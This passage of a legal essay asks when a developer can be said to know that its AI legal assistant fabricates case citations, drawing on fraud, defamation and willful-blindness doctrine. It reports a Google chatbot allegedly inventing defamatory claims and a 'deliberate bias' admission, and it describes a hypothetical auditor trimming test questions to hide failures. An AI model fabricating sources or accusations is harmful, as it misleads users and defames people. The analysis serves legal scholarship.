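Under the ruling, plaintiffs can still prove the company's knowledge by showing that one employee knew, or recklessly failed to know, that the company was breaking an important term of its contract. The court did not require that employee to be the one who submitted the claims. It thought the same evidence might have supported the verdict without combining what different employees knew, because some employees apparently knew about both the company's obligations and its other relationships.

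A publisher of reference works is a closer analogy for a company selling a research assistant. Mukasey (1988) considered a fraud claim against such a publisher in *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* Standard & Poor's had published a summary of the terms of some bonds issued by the airline Pan Am. A broker and two of its clients claimed that the summary had misled them about when they would receive interest. Employees of Standard & Poor's had understood the summary in different ways, and the plaintiffs argued that the publisher must therefore have been reckless.

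Mukasey, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected this. He accepted that a company may have collective knowledge, but held that it has a culpable state of mind only if a single individual has that state of mind. The plaintiffs had to show that Standard & Poor's knew the summary was false or seriously doubted it, and they had no evidence that any employee did. The invented company's testers, by contrast, have good reason to doubt the slogan if they ever see it.

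A closer example of Mukasey's is an earlier case in which a buyer's accounting department knew the price it had paid for some goods, and its legal department knew the maximum price under the contract. The Ninth Circuit refused to conclude from this that the buyer had knowingly overpaid. Knowledge at the invented company is similarly split between testers and marketers. But a company can profit from a misleading slogan, while a buyer has no reason to overpay on purpose, so we have more reason to ask whether somebody at the company knew the truth.

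### What senior people must have known

A rule that requires a guilty individual doesn't protect a company whose executives were well informed. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, the government accused American cigarette makers of defrauding smokers about the dangers of smoking. The D.C. Circuit (2009) held that a company's intent to defraud depends on the state of mind of the people who "made, ordered, or approved the statement". The judges were "dubious" about collective intent, but they upheld the finding of fraud.

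Some of the evidence concerned what individuals had learned. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the company's head of research had told him otherwise two years before. In 1977 a company lawyer sent Cullman a "warning" that industry-funded research had found that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. An executive at the industry's trade body wrote to its president that their basic position might lead to a finding that they were making misleading statements.

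The trial judge mostly inferred what people knew from their jobs, reasoning that chief executives and heads of research would be expected to know the results of research essential to their business. The appeals court accepted this inference.

A similar inference is plausible for developers. An executive who approves a reliability claim while the company publishes a system card will find it hard to deny knowing that the model fabricates. But a chief executive can know this without knowing how often it fabricates on questions about obscure law. The tobacco executives' public position contradicted the main conclusion of decades of research, whereas the invented company's slogan contradicts one line in a table of test results.

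Investors who sue for securities fraud face a similar problem, because they may be able to show that a company's statement was false without knowing who was responsible. Their complaint must make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Posner (2008) applied this test in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*, a case against a maker of fibre-optic network equipment. Tellabs told investors in February 2001 that its main product was "still going strong", although its largest customer had halved its orders the month before. It had announced the previous December that the successor product was "available now", but it shipped none in the following six months.

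Posner described two hypothetical cases. In the first, a clerk accidentally overstates a company's earnings, and senior managers repeat the figure in good faith. The company has no scienter, even if the managers were careless not to notice the mistake. In the second, General Motors announces that it sold one million SUVs in a year when it sold none. We can infer scienter without naming anyone, because the officials who approved such a dramatic announcement would have known enough about the company to see that it was false.

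The second example assumes that at least one official knew the truth, so it doesn't depend on collective intent. Posner excused investors only from identifying that person in their complaint. He let the case against Tellabs go forward because the statements concerned its two most important products, and he found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements had known they were false.

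The invented company also made its claim about its most important product. But "citations you can trust" is much less clearly false than the announcement about SUVs, because 98% of answers contain no fake case. If the slogan were "never cites a fake case", 20,000 fake cases a day would make it plainly false, and it would be hard to believe that nobody senior knew. A vague slogan is therefore harder to prove false and gives less reason to think that anyone knew it was misleading.

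Posner's list of people whose state of mind counts is slightly longer than the one in *Philip Morris*. It includes those who "furnish information or language" for a statement as well as those who make or approve it. The list comes from an earlier case, which Posner took to imply that a company is liable if an employee knowingly supplies false information to help the company, even if the managers who repeat it are innocent. He didn't decide the point because the investors hadn't argued it. Courts also disagree about how far corporate scienter extends. Covington notes that the Third Circuit, another appeals court, has declined to say whether it accepts a broader collective version.

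### Bringing malice home

Defamation law has a similar rule for public figures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking its own earlier news stories. The Supreme Court held that having those stories on file didn't show that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to prove that the people in the organisation who were responsible for publishing the advertisement had acted with actual malice. The invented company is in much the same position, because one department had the accurate figures and another produced the advertisement.

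Adams applied this "brought home" rule in *Starbuck*. In a newspaper case, the people responsible usually include the writer and the editor, but nobody at Google approves a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Those responsible might instead be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it or the staff who handle complaints.

Starbuck's written notices had reached Google's legal department, and at this stage he didn't have to show that they had also reached the engineers. Adams found little case law on how the rule applies to AI and was not convinced that the lawyers were outside the responsible group. She said that creating and managing AI tools is "certainly a team effort" and left the question until the parties had gathered evidence.

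Much depends on how courts define this group. If it includes everyone who worked on the model, a plaintiff will have hundreds of people to choose from, though one of them must still have had the required state of mind. It seems better to limit the group to people who could have stopped the output and whose job included deciding whether to do so. Their role is the closest to an editor's. A lawyer who receives a complaint and can order a block would qualify, but an engineer who worked on an early stage of training probably wouldn't.

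Adams also mentioned Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI invented its sources, because courts have held that inventing a story can be evidence of actual malice. This evidence is weaker for a language model than for a reporter, who knows when a source is invented, because the model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing. If actual malice must be attributed to a person, the invented sources help Starbuck only if someone responsible knew or strongly suspected that the AI was inventing sources about him.

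### The Justice Department's position

The US Justice Department has moved away from cases based on knowledge scattered across a company. In June 2025 it issued guidelines, quoted by Covington, instructing prosecutors in foreign bribery cases to focus on individuals' criminal misconduct and not "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, who was running the department's Criminal Division, said that prosecutors in these cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories".

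In December 2025 Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be attributed to the company under the law. Galeotti acknowledged that there may be exceptions.

Federal prosecutors therefore seem unlikely, for now, to charge a developer if one team knew the test results and another wrote the advertisement. But the policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a later administration could reverse it and still have time to prosecute today's conduct. Lawyers at Covington call any narrowing of these theories welcome for corporate defendants, but they still warn companies not to relax their compliance efforts.

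### One forwarded email

On almost any view, the invented company knows the 60% figure, because individual testers learned it through their work. It is harder to say whether the company knows that its slogan is misleading, since that requires someone to compare the slogan with the figure. The table covers the case where the marketers honestly believe the slogan and nobody has made the comparison.

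| Approach | Does the company know the slogan is misleading? | Is it guilty of fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* alone | No, because no employee does | No |
| Collective knowledge, as in *Bank of New England* | Yes, in that it knows both facts | Not without a culpable employee or something like flagrant indifference |
| *Science Applications* | No, unless an individual knew or was reckless | No |
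| *First Equity* and *Philip Morris* | Perhaps, but this isn't enough for fraud | No |
| *Tellabs* | Only if somebody senior must have known | Probably not, because the slogan is too vague |

The marketers' honesty is an important assumption. If they knew they had no basis for vouching for the citations, they could have scienter of their own under section 526 of the Restatement, and the plaintiff wouldn't need to combine two people's states of mind. The testers' figures would then serve only as evidence that the slogan was misleading, which can be proved without showing that anyone knew it. The marketers' best reply would be that they assumed somebody had tested the product and would have warned them of a serious problem. That may be careless, but it resembles the tramway directors' belief that government consent was a formality.

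Now suppose a tester emails the results to the head of marketing a week before the launch. If she reads them, understands that the slogan will mislead lawyers who work on obscure law, and approves it anyway to increase sales, the plaintiff no longer needs a theory of collective knowledge. One person had the required state of mind and approved the statement for the company's benefit, so *respondeat superior* makes the company liable for fraud if the plaintiff can prove the other elements, such as reliance and loss. Every approach in the table would allow that result.

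What the email contains also matters. If it gives only the 2% average, she might honestly think that the slogan is fair. If it gives the 60% figure for obscure law, she will find that much harder to argue. And if she never opens the email, the plaintiff can prove only that somebody sent it, although a jury might not believe her. (If she leaves it unopened because she suspects what it contains, the law of willful blindness may treat her as knowing.)

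An email in the other direction could be just as damaging. Suppose the marketers send their draft to a tester who knows it is misleading but, because the company needs the sales, replies that it looks fine. Even if the marketers are innocent, the company could be liable through the tester, who helped approve the statement and gave them false information for the company's benefit.

The case would be different if the tester first saw the slogan on a billboard and did nothing. One person would then know both facts, but under *Philip Morris* this wouldn't be enough, because the tester neither made nor approved the slogan. Under *Science Applications*, the result might be different if the company had sold the assistant to a federal agency and promised a level of accuracy, because the employee who knows about a breach doesn't have to be the one who submits the bill.

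Nobody approves each fake citation, so the closest thing to approval is the decision to release the assistant. At the invented company, the people who made that decision hadn't seen the test results. At a real developer, executives who approve both a model and its system card have probably seen at least the main results. If those include the fabrication rate for a recognisable kind of question, premise 4 may be easier to establish for the model's answers than for a slogan written by a separate team. The developer could still argue that the answers aren't its own representations, or that releasing the model was reasonable despite the errors.

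All these approaches, including collective knowledge, start from what people know. Suppose a program tests the assistant every night and stores the 60% figure in a database that no employee has opened. There would be no tester to forward the email, and no employee would know the figure, so there would be nothing to combine with the marketers' knowledge of the slogan.

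## Knowledge held in systems rather than people

The hypothetical company could look up the 60% figure in its unread database in seconds, even though nobody there knows it. Because of cases like this, some scholars have looked for a company's knowledge in how it organises information or in the machines that store it.

### Information and knowledge

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Mihailis Diamantis (2019) thinks American courts overlook the difference between information and knowledge when they judge companies. The paper opens with an example of this difference. If somebody hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to tell whether you have five dollars, but you don't know until you add up the money and get $4.94.

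Under *respondeat superior*, a company knows something only if a single employee knows it, so companies benefit from spreading information thinly. In large companies, this happens without any effort. Courts that use collective knowledge err in the opposite direction, because they attribute to the company conclusions nobody drew, as well as the facts its employees know, and set no limit on how far this can go. Prosecutors can then charge a company with knowing something it merely failed to work out, which is closer to negligence.

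Diamantis would set the limit with two variables, effort and obviousness. Effort is how much work the company would have to do to gather and process the information an employee would need to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is whether companies of a similar size in the same industry would draw it. The less effort a conclusion takes and the more obvious it is, the more willing a court should be to treat the company as knowing it. Diamantis wrote mainly about criminal law but thinks the argument also applies to civil cases with modest changes.

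Diamantis finds philosophers' accounts of group knowledge unsuitable. Jennifer Lackey's account requires a significant percentage of the group's members to know the fact. Frederick Schmitt's allows a group to know something that no member knows, but only if every member would accept the reason for believing it. Diamantis objects that, under Schmitt's condition, a company could avoid knowing anything technical by hiring one untrained summer intern.

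At the invented company, somebody has to compare the 60% figure with the slogan, which takes little effort because it requires only one database query. If other developers routinely check their advertising against their test results, the conclusion is also obvious, and a court using Diamantis's test should find that the company knows its slogan is misleading. The answer would be different for a fault that testers could find only by reading thousands of real cases to check the assistant's descriptions of them.

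But a company that fails to draw an easy and obvious conclusion seems merely negligent. Diamantis partly answers this by pointing out that criminal law already treats some states of mind, including willful blindness, as knowledge because they are equally blameworthy. A willfully blind person at least suspects the truth, though, and perhaps nobody at the invented company did. The test seems better suited to deciding what a company should have known than what it did know.

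### Intention in a company's systems

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes a model called systems intentionality. Bant holds that a company's systems, policies and practices manifest its state of mind, so a court can examine them instead of looking for a guilty senior manager. If a company adopts and keeps using a sales method that misleads customers, the method is evidence of what the company intends.

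The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold vocational courses. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, the college removed two controls that had reduced a known risk of student exploitation. The judges unanimously found that the college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, and they held its chief executive liable as an accessory.

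According to Bant's research profile at the University of Western Australia, Justices Gordon and Edelman cited the model in separate judgments and treated corporate intention and knowledge consistently with it. Two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's reasoning. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* interprets the decision more broadly, as a High Court finding that companies think and act through their systems, with consequences for misconduct involving AI. This somewhat overstates the decision, since only two of the seven judges clearly adopted the model and the case concerned a civil wrong under consumer law, not fraud.

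The college fits the model well because people there had used the controls against a known risk and then removed them. Suppose the invented company had connected its assistant to a citation checker, watched the number of fake cases fall, and then disconnected the checker because it slowed the answers down. A court following Bant could infer that the company was willing to tolerate fake cases, even if no single employee knew about every step. It would be harder to infer that the company wanted anyone to believe the cases were real. The assistant's tendency to fabricate is weaker evidence of intention than the company's decision to disconnect the checker, because the tendency emerged from training and nobody adopted it as a policy.

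### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows. The starting point is a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook or a phone can function as part of its owner's mind. Perrier applies this to a company's databases and AI systems, and gives each procedure the company could use to establish a fact a score between 0 and 1:

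score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The reference time depends on the context. The error rate combines mistakes in finding documents, generating text from them and checking the result. If each stage goes wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the combined error rate is about 14%. Perrier would also have the company allow for the limits of its testing. If a procedure made errors on 5% of 1,000 test questions, the true rate is at most about 9%, with 95% confidence, by one standard formula.

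The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which varies with the stakes and the legal standard. The table applies the formula to the invented company, using made-up times and error rates, a reference time of an eight-hour working day, and a threshold of 0.7.

| Fact to establish | Procedure | Time | Error rate | Score |
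|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fabrication rate on obscure law | Look up the nightly test result | 1 minute | 2% | 0.98 |
| The fabrication rate on obscure law | Check a sample of answers by hand | 5 working days | 1% | 0.17 |
| Whether a particular citation is fake | Search a legal database | 1 second | 5% | 0.95 |
| Whether a particular citation is fake | Ask the assistant if the case exists | 5 seconds | 40% | 0.60 |

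Perrier then uses the scores to distinguish several legal states of mind.

| State of mind | Perrier's test | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure with a high enough score | It runs the nightly test, so it knows the 60% rate |
| Constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) | A good enough procedure was available, but the company didn't run it | It could have searched for each citation in a second |
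| Willful blindness | The company deliberately avoided a cheap and very reliable procedure | A manager who suspects the result forbids the search |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable | It lets the assistant vouch for its own citations, knowing the 40% error rate |
| Negligence | The company failed to build systems that could establish important facts | It never tests the assistant on law at all |

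The first row resolves the puzzle of the unread database, but only by counting a completed test as knowledge even if nobody reads the result. More surprisingly, under the second row the company would have constructive knowledge of every fake citation, because it could have looked each one up, even though its testers can predict only how often they occur. Constructive knowledge wouldn't prove fraud, which requires more than a failure to find out.

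The choice of reference time can decide the outcome. Perrier simulated two companies searching 62 documents for evidence of misconduct, some of it hidden behind euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company used a keyword search, and the other used a newer search method with GPT-4 checking the results. On two of the four tasks, the keyword search found everything it needed without error, but it took about six seconds and so scored only 0.62 or 0.63. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the company counted as not knowing facts it had correctly established. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds, at which even a perfect procedure fails if it takes longer than 4.3 seconds. Perrier calls these toy simulations, and a court could choose a more sensible reference time, but that choice would decide much of the case.

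An error rate alone also doesn't show how reliable a warning is. Suppose each answer cites one case, and the database search misclassifies 5% of fake cases and 5% of real ones. Over a day's million answers, it would flag 19,000 fake cases and 49,000 real ones, so only 28% of the flagged cases would be fake. On obscure law, it would flag 5,700 fake cases and 200 real ones, so 97% would be fake, even though the search is still 95% accurate. Someone who saw a flag would therefore be aware of a high probability that the case was fake if it concerned obscure law, but not if it was picked at random.

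### A model's predictions as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts analyse an AI system as if it had aims and foresight, but only to trace responsibility back to the people who built and used it. They don't try to decide what a company or its AI knows. They reject legal personhood for AI, partly because critics fear it would shield its builders and users. Delaware officials, who seem less worried about this, announced a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal.

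Mukherjee and Chang would treat what developers trained a system to achieve as evidence of their intent, what it can predict as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of whether they took enough care. If a developer rewarded a system for keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, and harmful content was a foreseeable result, they think this might show recklessness or negligence but not a specific intent to harm. Training that rewards guessing seems similar, because the developer wants right answers and fabrications are a foreseeable by-product.

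They describe two kinds of machine foresight. One is the knowledge contained in the training data. They argue that a developer who trains a model on text describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk, though they leave the limits of this argument to the courts. Taken literally, the argument goes much too far, because a large model's training data covers an enormous range of subjects, and a developer can't know all of it any more than a library's owner can know what is in every book. The training data also does little to expose a fake case, since it is unlikely to mention the case at all.

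More useful evidence comes from systems that produce confidence scores or log warnings about their own outputs. Mukherjee and Chang compare these records to a manufacturer's internal safety documents. In a case against Ford, a California court relied on the company's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that Ford knew about the risks of its fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang also cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that carried no radios to receive weather warnings. They think a developer that ignores its system's warnings is in a weaker position than the tugboat operators, who never received any.

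The comparison with Ford is imperfect because people wrote Ford's analyses, so somebody at the company knew what was in them. A model can calculate a low confidence score and send the answer without anyone seeing the score. At most, the score shows what the developer could have foreseen if it had looked.

### The alleged admission in *Starbuck*

Starbuck's complaint against Google relies on a different kind of machine evidence, the chatbot's statements about itself. The chatbot allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically, including Starbuck. It also allegedly stated that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another response, in which the chatbot described a "specific and dangerous tendency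 to fabricate information" about him.

Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to accept the AI's output about the number of users, while his case depended on the AI being routinely wrong about him. Google also argued that manipulative prompts had produced the statement about engineered bias. Its spokesperson similarly told the press that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

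Adams refused to disregard either statement before discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence. She thought it possible that the AI could review and understand its own programming, therefore knew that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. If so, Google had acted deliberately, not just recklessly. Adams called the theory "sensational" but was applying Delaware's lenient standard for a motion to dismiss. She reasoned that rejecting the user figure as unreliable would mean inferring, in Google's favour, that the AI never told the truth.

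Google's objection doesn't quite show a contradiction, because Starbuck can consistently say that the chatbot invented his criminal record but described its own design correctly. The bigger difficulty is how the chatbot could have known about its design. A chatbot normally answers questions about its design as it answers any others, by predicting text, and it has no special access to the motives of Google's executives. It could report the number of users accurately if Google had connected it to the right records, but otherwise 2,843,917 looks made up, like the page number in a fake citation. If the statement about bias is false, the chatbot fabricated an accusation against Google as well as against Starbuck.

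The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) argues that an AI's statements about the facts aren't evidence of those facts, and that the actual malice has to be Google's, not the AI's. This seems right if the statements are treated as testimony, though they may still suggest what to look for. Starbuck's lawyers could ask for the full conversation to see whether the user had suggested the idea of political bias. They could also put the same questions to the chatbot in fresh conversations and see whether the number of users it gave changed. A real effort to defame conservatives should also have left traces in Google's training data, in the answers its engineers chose to reward, or in the instructions they gave the model.

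### Logged confidence scores

A logged confidence score avoids some of these problems. The system calculates it when it produces the answer, before there is any lawsuit and without anyone asking leading questions. It does so for thousands of other answers too, so the developer can compare the scores with the results. (This doesn't apply to a chatbot that merely writes "I'm 90% sure" in its reply, which is closer to testimony.)

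Perrier warns that courts shouldn't treat a model's raw probability scores as beliefs. A model may give a true sentence a low probability because there are many other ways to word it. The scores are useful only if they match how often the model's answers are right. Training can make that match worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, but Perrier notes that developers can often improve it without retraining the whole model.

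Suppose the invented company logs a confidence score for every answer on obscure law. In one day, the system gives 10,000 answers and marks 5,000 of them as low-confidence. The testers find a fake case in 4,500 of the low-confidence answers and in 1,500 of the others. The fabrication rate is 60% overall, but 90% for low-confidence answers and 30% for the rest, and the company can tell which group an answer belongs to before sending it. A tester who knows these rates and sees a low score is aware of a high probability that the answer contains a fake case, but can't be certain.

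A signal inside the model isn't the developer's knowledge just because it exists. If nobody has extracted or tested it, it is only information, like the three sums of money before anyone adds them up. Once the company has tested the score and found that it works, people there know that low-confidence answers are usually false and how to recognise them. The company would then have a poor excuse if it said that nobody had looked at the score for a particular answer, because it could have programmed the assistant to withhold every low-confidence answer.

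Whether this would satisfy a court depends on the legal claim. A database of confidence scores is much like the newspaper's files in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which didn't prove actual malice on their own. Perrier would reply that a company's ignorance is harder to excuse when it can search its records in milliseconds. That is a good argument for negligence, but actual malice and fraud require that somebody knew a statement was false or at least doubted it. For those claims, the database helps a plaintiff most if the people who released the model knew what low scores meant.

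Counting every log as knowledge would also give developers a reason to stop keeping logs, much as *respondeat superior* gives companies a reason to keep their employees uninformed. Diamantis's test would weaken that incentive. If confidence scores are easy to record and competitors use them, a developer would gain little by discarding its own, because a court could still treat it as knowing what the scores would have shown.

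## Willful blindness

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if that person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Criminal defendants have long claimed ignorance to escape liability, and a developer may hope to do the same by not testing its model or by discarding the results.

### From a secret compartment to a copied fryer

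The best-known American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a bar in Tijuana, a stranger offered Charles Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed a "void" that he didn't investigate. Customs found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had found nothing, so he assumed the people at the border wouldn't either.

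Prosecutors had to prove that Jewell knowingly possessed the marijuana. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him even if he didn't know about the drug, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't certain of. It also expected drug traffickers to fully exploit any rule that excused them for not looking.

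Judge Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues dissented. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent even if it contains drugs, because he has no reason to suspect that it does. Kennedy objected that the trial judge's instruction didn't require Jewell to be aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and didn't protect him if he actually believed that it contained none. The Ninth Circuit's later model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, corrects both omissions and also excludes people who were only careless or foolish.

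The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil claim in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion, and Pentalpha started selling its fryers.

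SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge of the infringement. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion held that willful blindness would do instead, and gave it two requirements:

1. Belief: the person "must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists".
2. Avoidance: the person "must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

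The evidence for belief was that Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, held American patents and knew that products made for sale abroad don't usually carry American patent markings, so he could infer very little from the lack of markings on the fryer from Hong Kong. The best evidence of avoidance was that Sham didn't tell the lawyer the company's fryer was a copy. Alito could not "fathom what motive" Sham had for this, other than preparing to deny everything if the company was later accused of infringement.

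The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk that SEB had a patent. Alito thought this was too easy to prove, because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and someone can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant. He placed willful blindness above recklessness and negligence, because a willfully blind person "can almost be said to have actually known" the truth.

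These distinctions are less clear in practice. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, reviewed hundreds of recent cases and found that courts almost never define "high probability". It could mean 20%, 40% or near certainty, although Simons thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50%. Courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as telling an employee not to inquire, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has accepted a purely mental decision not to ask. Jurors may struggle too, since people in experiments couldn't reliably tell knowledge from recklessness. Simons would suspend the doctrine until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and consistently.

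### Avoiding the truth in a newspaper office

Defamation law has a similar idea that can cover people who simply didn't look. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989) concerned a 1983 election for municipal judge in Hamilton, Ohio. A week before the vote, the local newspaper, which supported the incumbent, quoted a woman who accused the challenger, Connaughton, of "dirty tricks". She said he had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for their help with a bribery investigation.

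The sister was the most important witness to the alleged bribery, but nobody at the newspaper interviewed her. The editorial director had tapes of relevant interviews but didn't play them. He testified that he expected to learn nothing new. The jury evidently didn't believe him and awarded Connaughton $200,000.

The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that even an extreme departure from normal reporting standards doesn't prove actual malice on its own. But the newspaper had also engaged in what LSD.law's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton*, a summary for law students, calls "purposeful avoidance of the truth".

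Actual malice includes reckless disregard for the truth, so Connaughton didn't have to show that the newspaper's ignorance amounted to knowledge. Plaintiffs alleging fraud don't have to show this either where courts accept recklessness. For those claims, avoiding the truth is mainly evidence that someone had doubts. The full doctrine of willful blindness matters most when a law requires knowledge.

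### Why ignorance might count as knowledge

*Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) describes the chief executive of a car company who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter to him again, and to avoid discussing it with any engineers who might know the answer. His suspicion is correct. If ignorance were always a defence, he could profit from the fraud and avoid punishment by refusing to hear about it.

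Courts usually justify treating a willfully ignorant person as if he knew by appealing to the equal-culpability thesis. Under this thesis, a person who is willfully ignorant of an incriminating fact is at least as culpable as someone who knows it and commits the same act in otherwise identical circumstances.

This seems too broad as a general rule, because people can have decent reasons for not asking. Simons describes a lawyer whose professional obligations prevent her from investigating her doubts about a client's testimony, and a parent who ignores an adult child's suspicious package because the two have only recently reconciled. Sarch therefore restricts the thesis to people whose ignorance involves a sufficiently culpable breach of a duty to inform themselves. They are already reckless because they act despite their suspicions, and the breach makes them culpable enough to treat as if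 they knew.

Simons recounts another of Sarch's examples, in which a drug company declines to study a possible danger to a small number of patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable treatment. Sarch thinks that even if this decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that knew its drug would harm those patients. The developer of a medical assistant might reasonably make the same argument. That argument would be a poor excuse for the invented company, since lawyers already have databases of real cases and could wait a few weeks for its assistant.

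The main objection to the doctrine is that ignorance isn't knowledge, whatever its cause. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, illustrate this with two people who correctly believe, on the same inadequate evidence, that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to test it. Jones has a ruby and knows that scratching it with the gem would settle the question, but prefers not to find out. Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, and Jones has no more evidence than Smith, so Jones doesn't know either. Husak and Callender add that courts often assert that willfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, but seldom argue for it, and that nobody has an adequate theory for measuring culpability.

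Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He repeated his view from *Jewell* that judges shouldn't substitute another state of mind for the one a statute requires, even if the two are equally blameworthy. He also argued that blameworthiness may be a reason to punish criminals but has little to do with patent law, which exists to promote useful inventions.

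Husak and Callender seem right that many willfully blind people lack knowledge. Sarch accepts this and calls the doctrine a legal fiction, but thinks a fiction can be justified if courts limit it. Kennedy's point about blame is a good one for civil claims, but a better justification there is probably that companies would otherwise benefit from refusing to run cheap tests.

The diamond example also suggests that the fiction should credit a company with, at most, what it would have learned by looking. If the invented company had avoided testing its assistant on obscure law, a court could treat it as knowing the 60% rate, but not as knowing which citations were fake, because the test wouldn't have shown that. Simons notes that courts have applied the doctrine only to existing circumstances, such as the contents of a car, and not to the future results of someone's conduct. The doctrine therefore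 fits the claim that a slogan was misleading better than the claim that the company knew about future fabrications.

### Five ways of not finding out

Suppose the invented company has never calculated a figure for obscure law, although the true rate is still 60%. It could easily estimate the rate. A paralegal who takes five minutes to look up each citation could check 100 answers in a little over eight hours, and the measured rate would very probably fall between 50% and 70%.

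Perrier would count skipping such an easy check as a deliberate choice, and the omission does look suspicious when the check is so easy. But under *Global-Tech*, a plaintiff must also show that someone believed the problem was highly probable. Few people write such a belief down, so the evidence will usually be indirect. The U.S. Court of International Trade has accepted indirect evidence as proof of deliberate ignorance in a civil penalty case about fraud.

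The company might advertise its assistant to specialists in an obscure field of law and never measure how often it fabricates in that field. Its engineers, who know that models do badly on rare subjects, probably suspect a problem. If the executive who approves the advertising sincerely believes that the assistant is reliable, she isn't willfully blind. Even if she has suspicions, failing to order a test probably isn't avoidance under *Global-Tech*, though the Seventh Circuit might disagree if she consciously decided not to ask. A plaintiff would have a much better case with an email in which she rejected an engineer's offer to run the eight-hour test, or with records showing that the company tested every field it sold to except this one.

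Without such evidence, the company is at most reckless. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that criminal law has too few tools against people who recklessly remain ignorant, and would let some repeated failures of this kind substitute for knowledge. A plaintiff suing over the slogan may not need that reform. An executive who tells specialists to trust the citations, knowing nobody has checked any, comes close to fraud under section 526 of the Restatement, because she implies that she has a basis for her claim when she knows she doesn't.

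Choosing a test because it will miss the problem is more clearly willful blindness. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's questions would include about ten on obscure law. It would turn up roughly 20 fake cases, six of them in those ten answers, and the company could honestly report a 2% average. But suppose the head of testing strongly suspects that the assistant does badly on obscure law, and removes those questions before giving the sample to an outside auditor, who finds a rate of 1.4% and approves the product. This satisfies both requirements, and is much like asking a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copied fryer. An earlier version of the test that included the removed questions would be strong evidence, especially alongside messages about why he removed them. A developer that uses the same popular test as its competitors is harder to accuse of willful blindness,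 even if it knows the test's weaknesses, because customers want to compare products.

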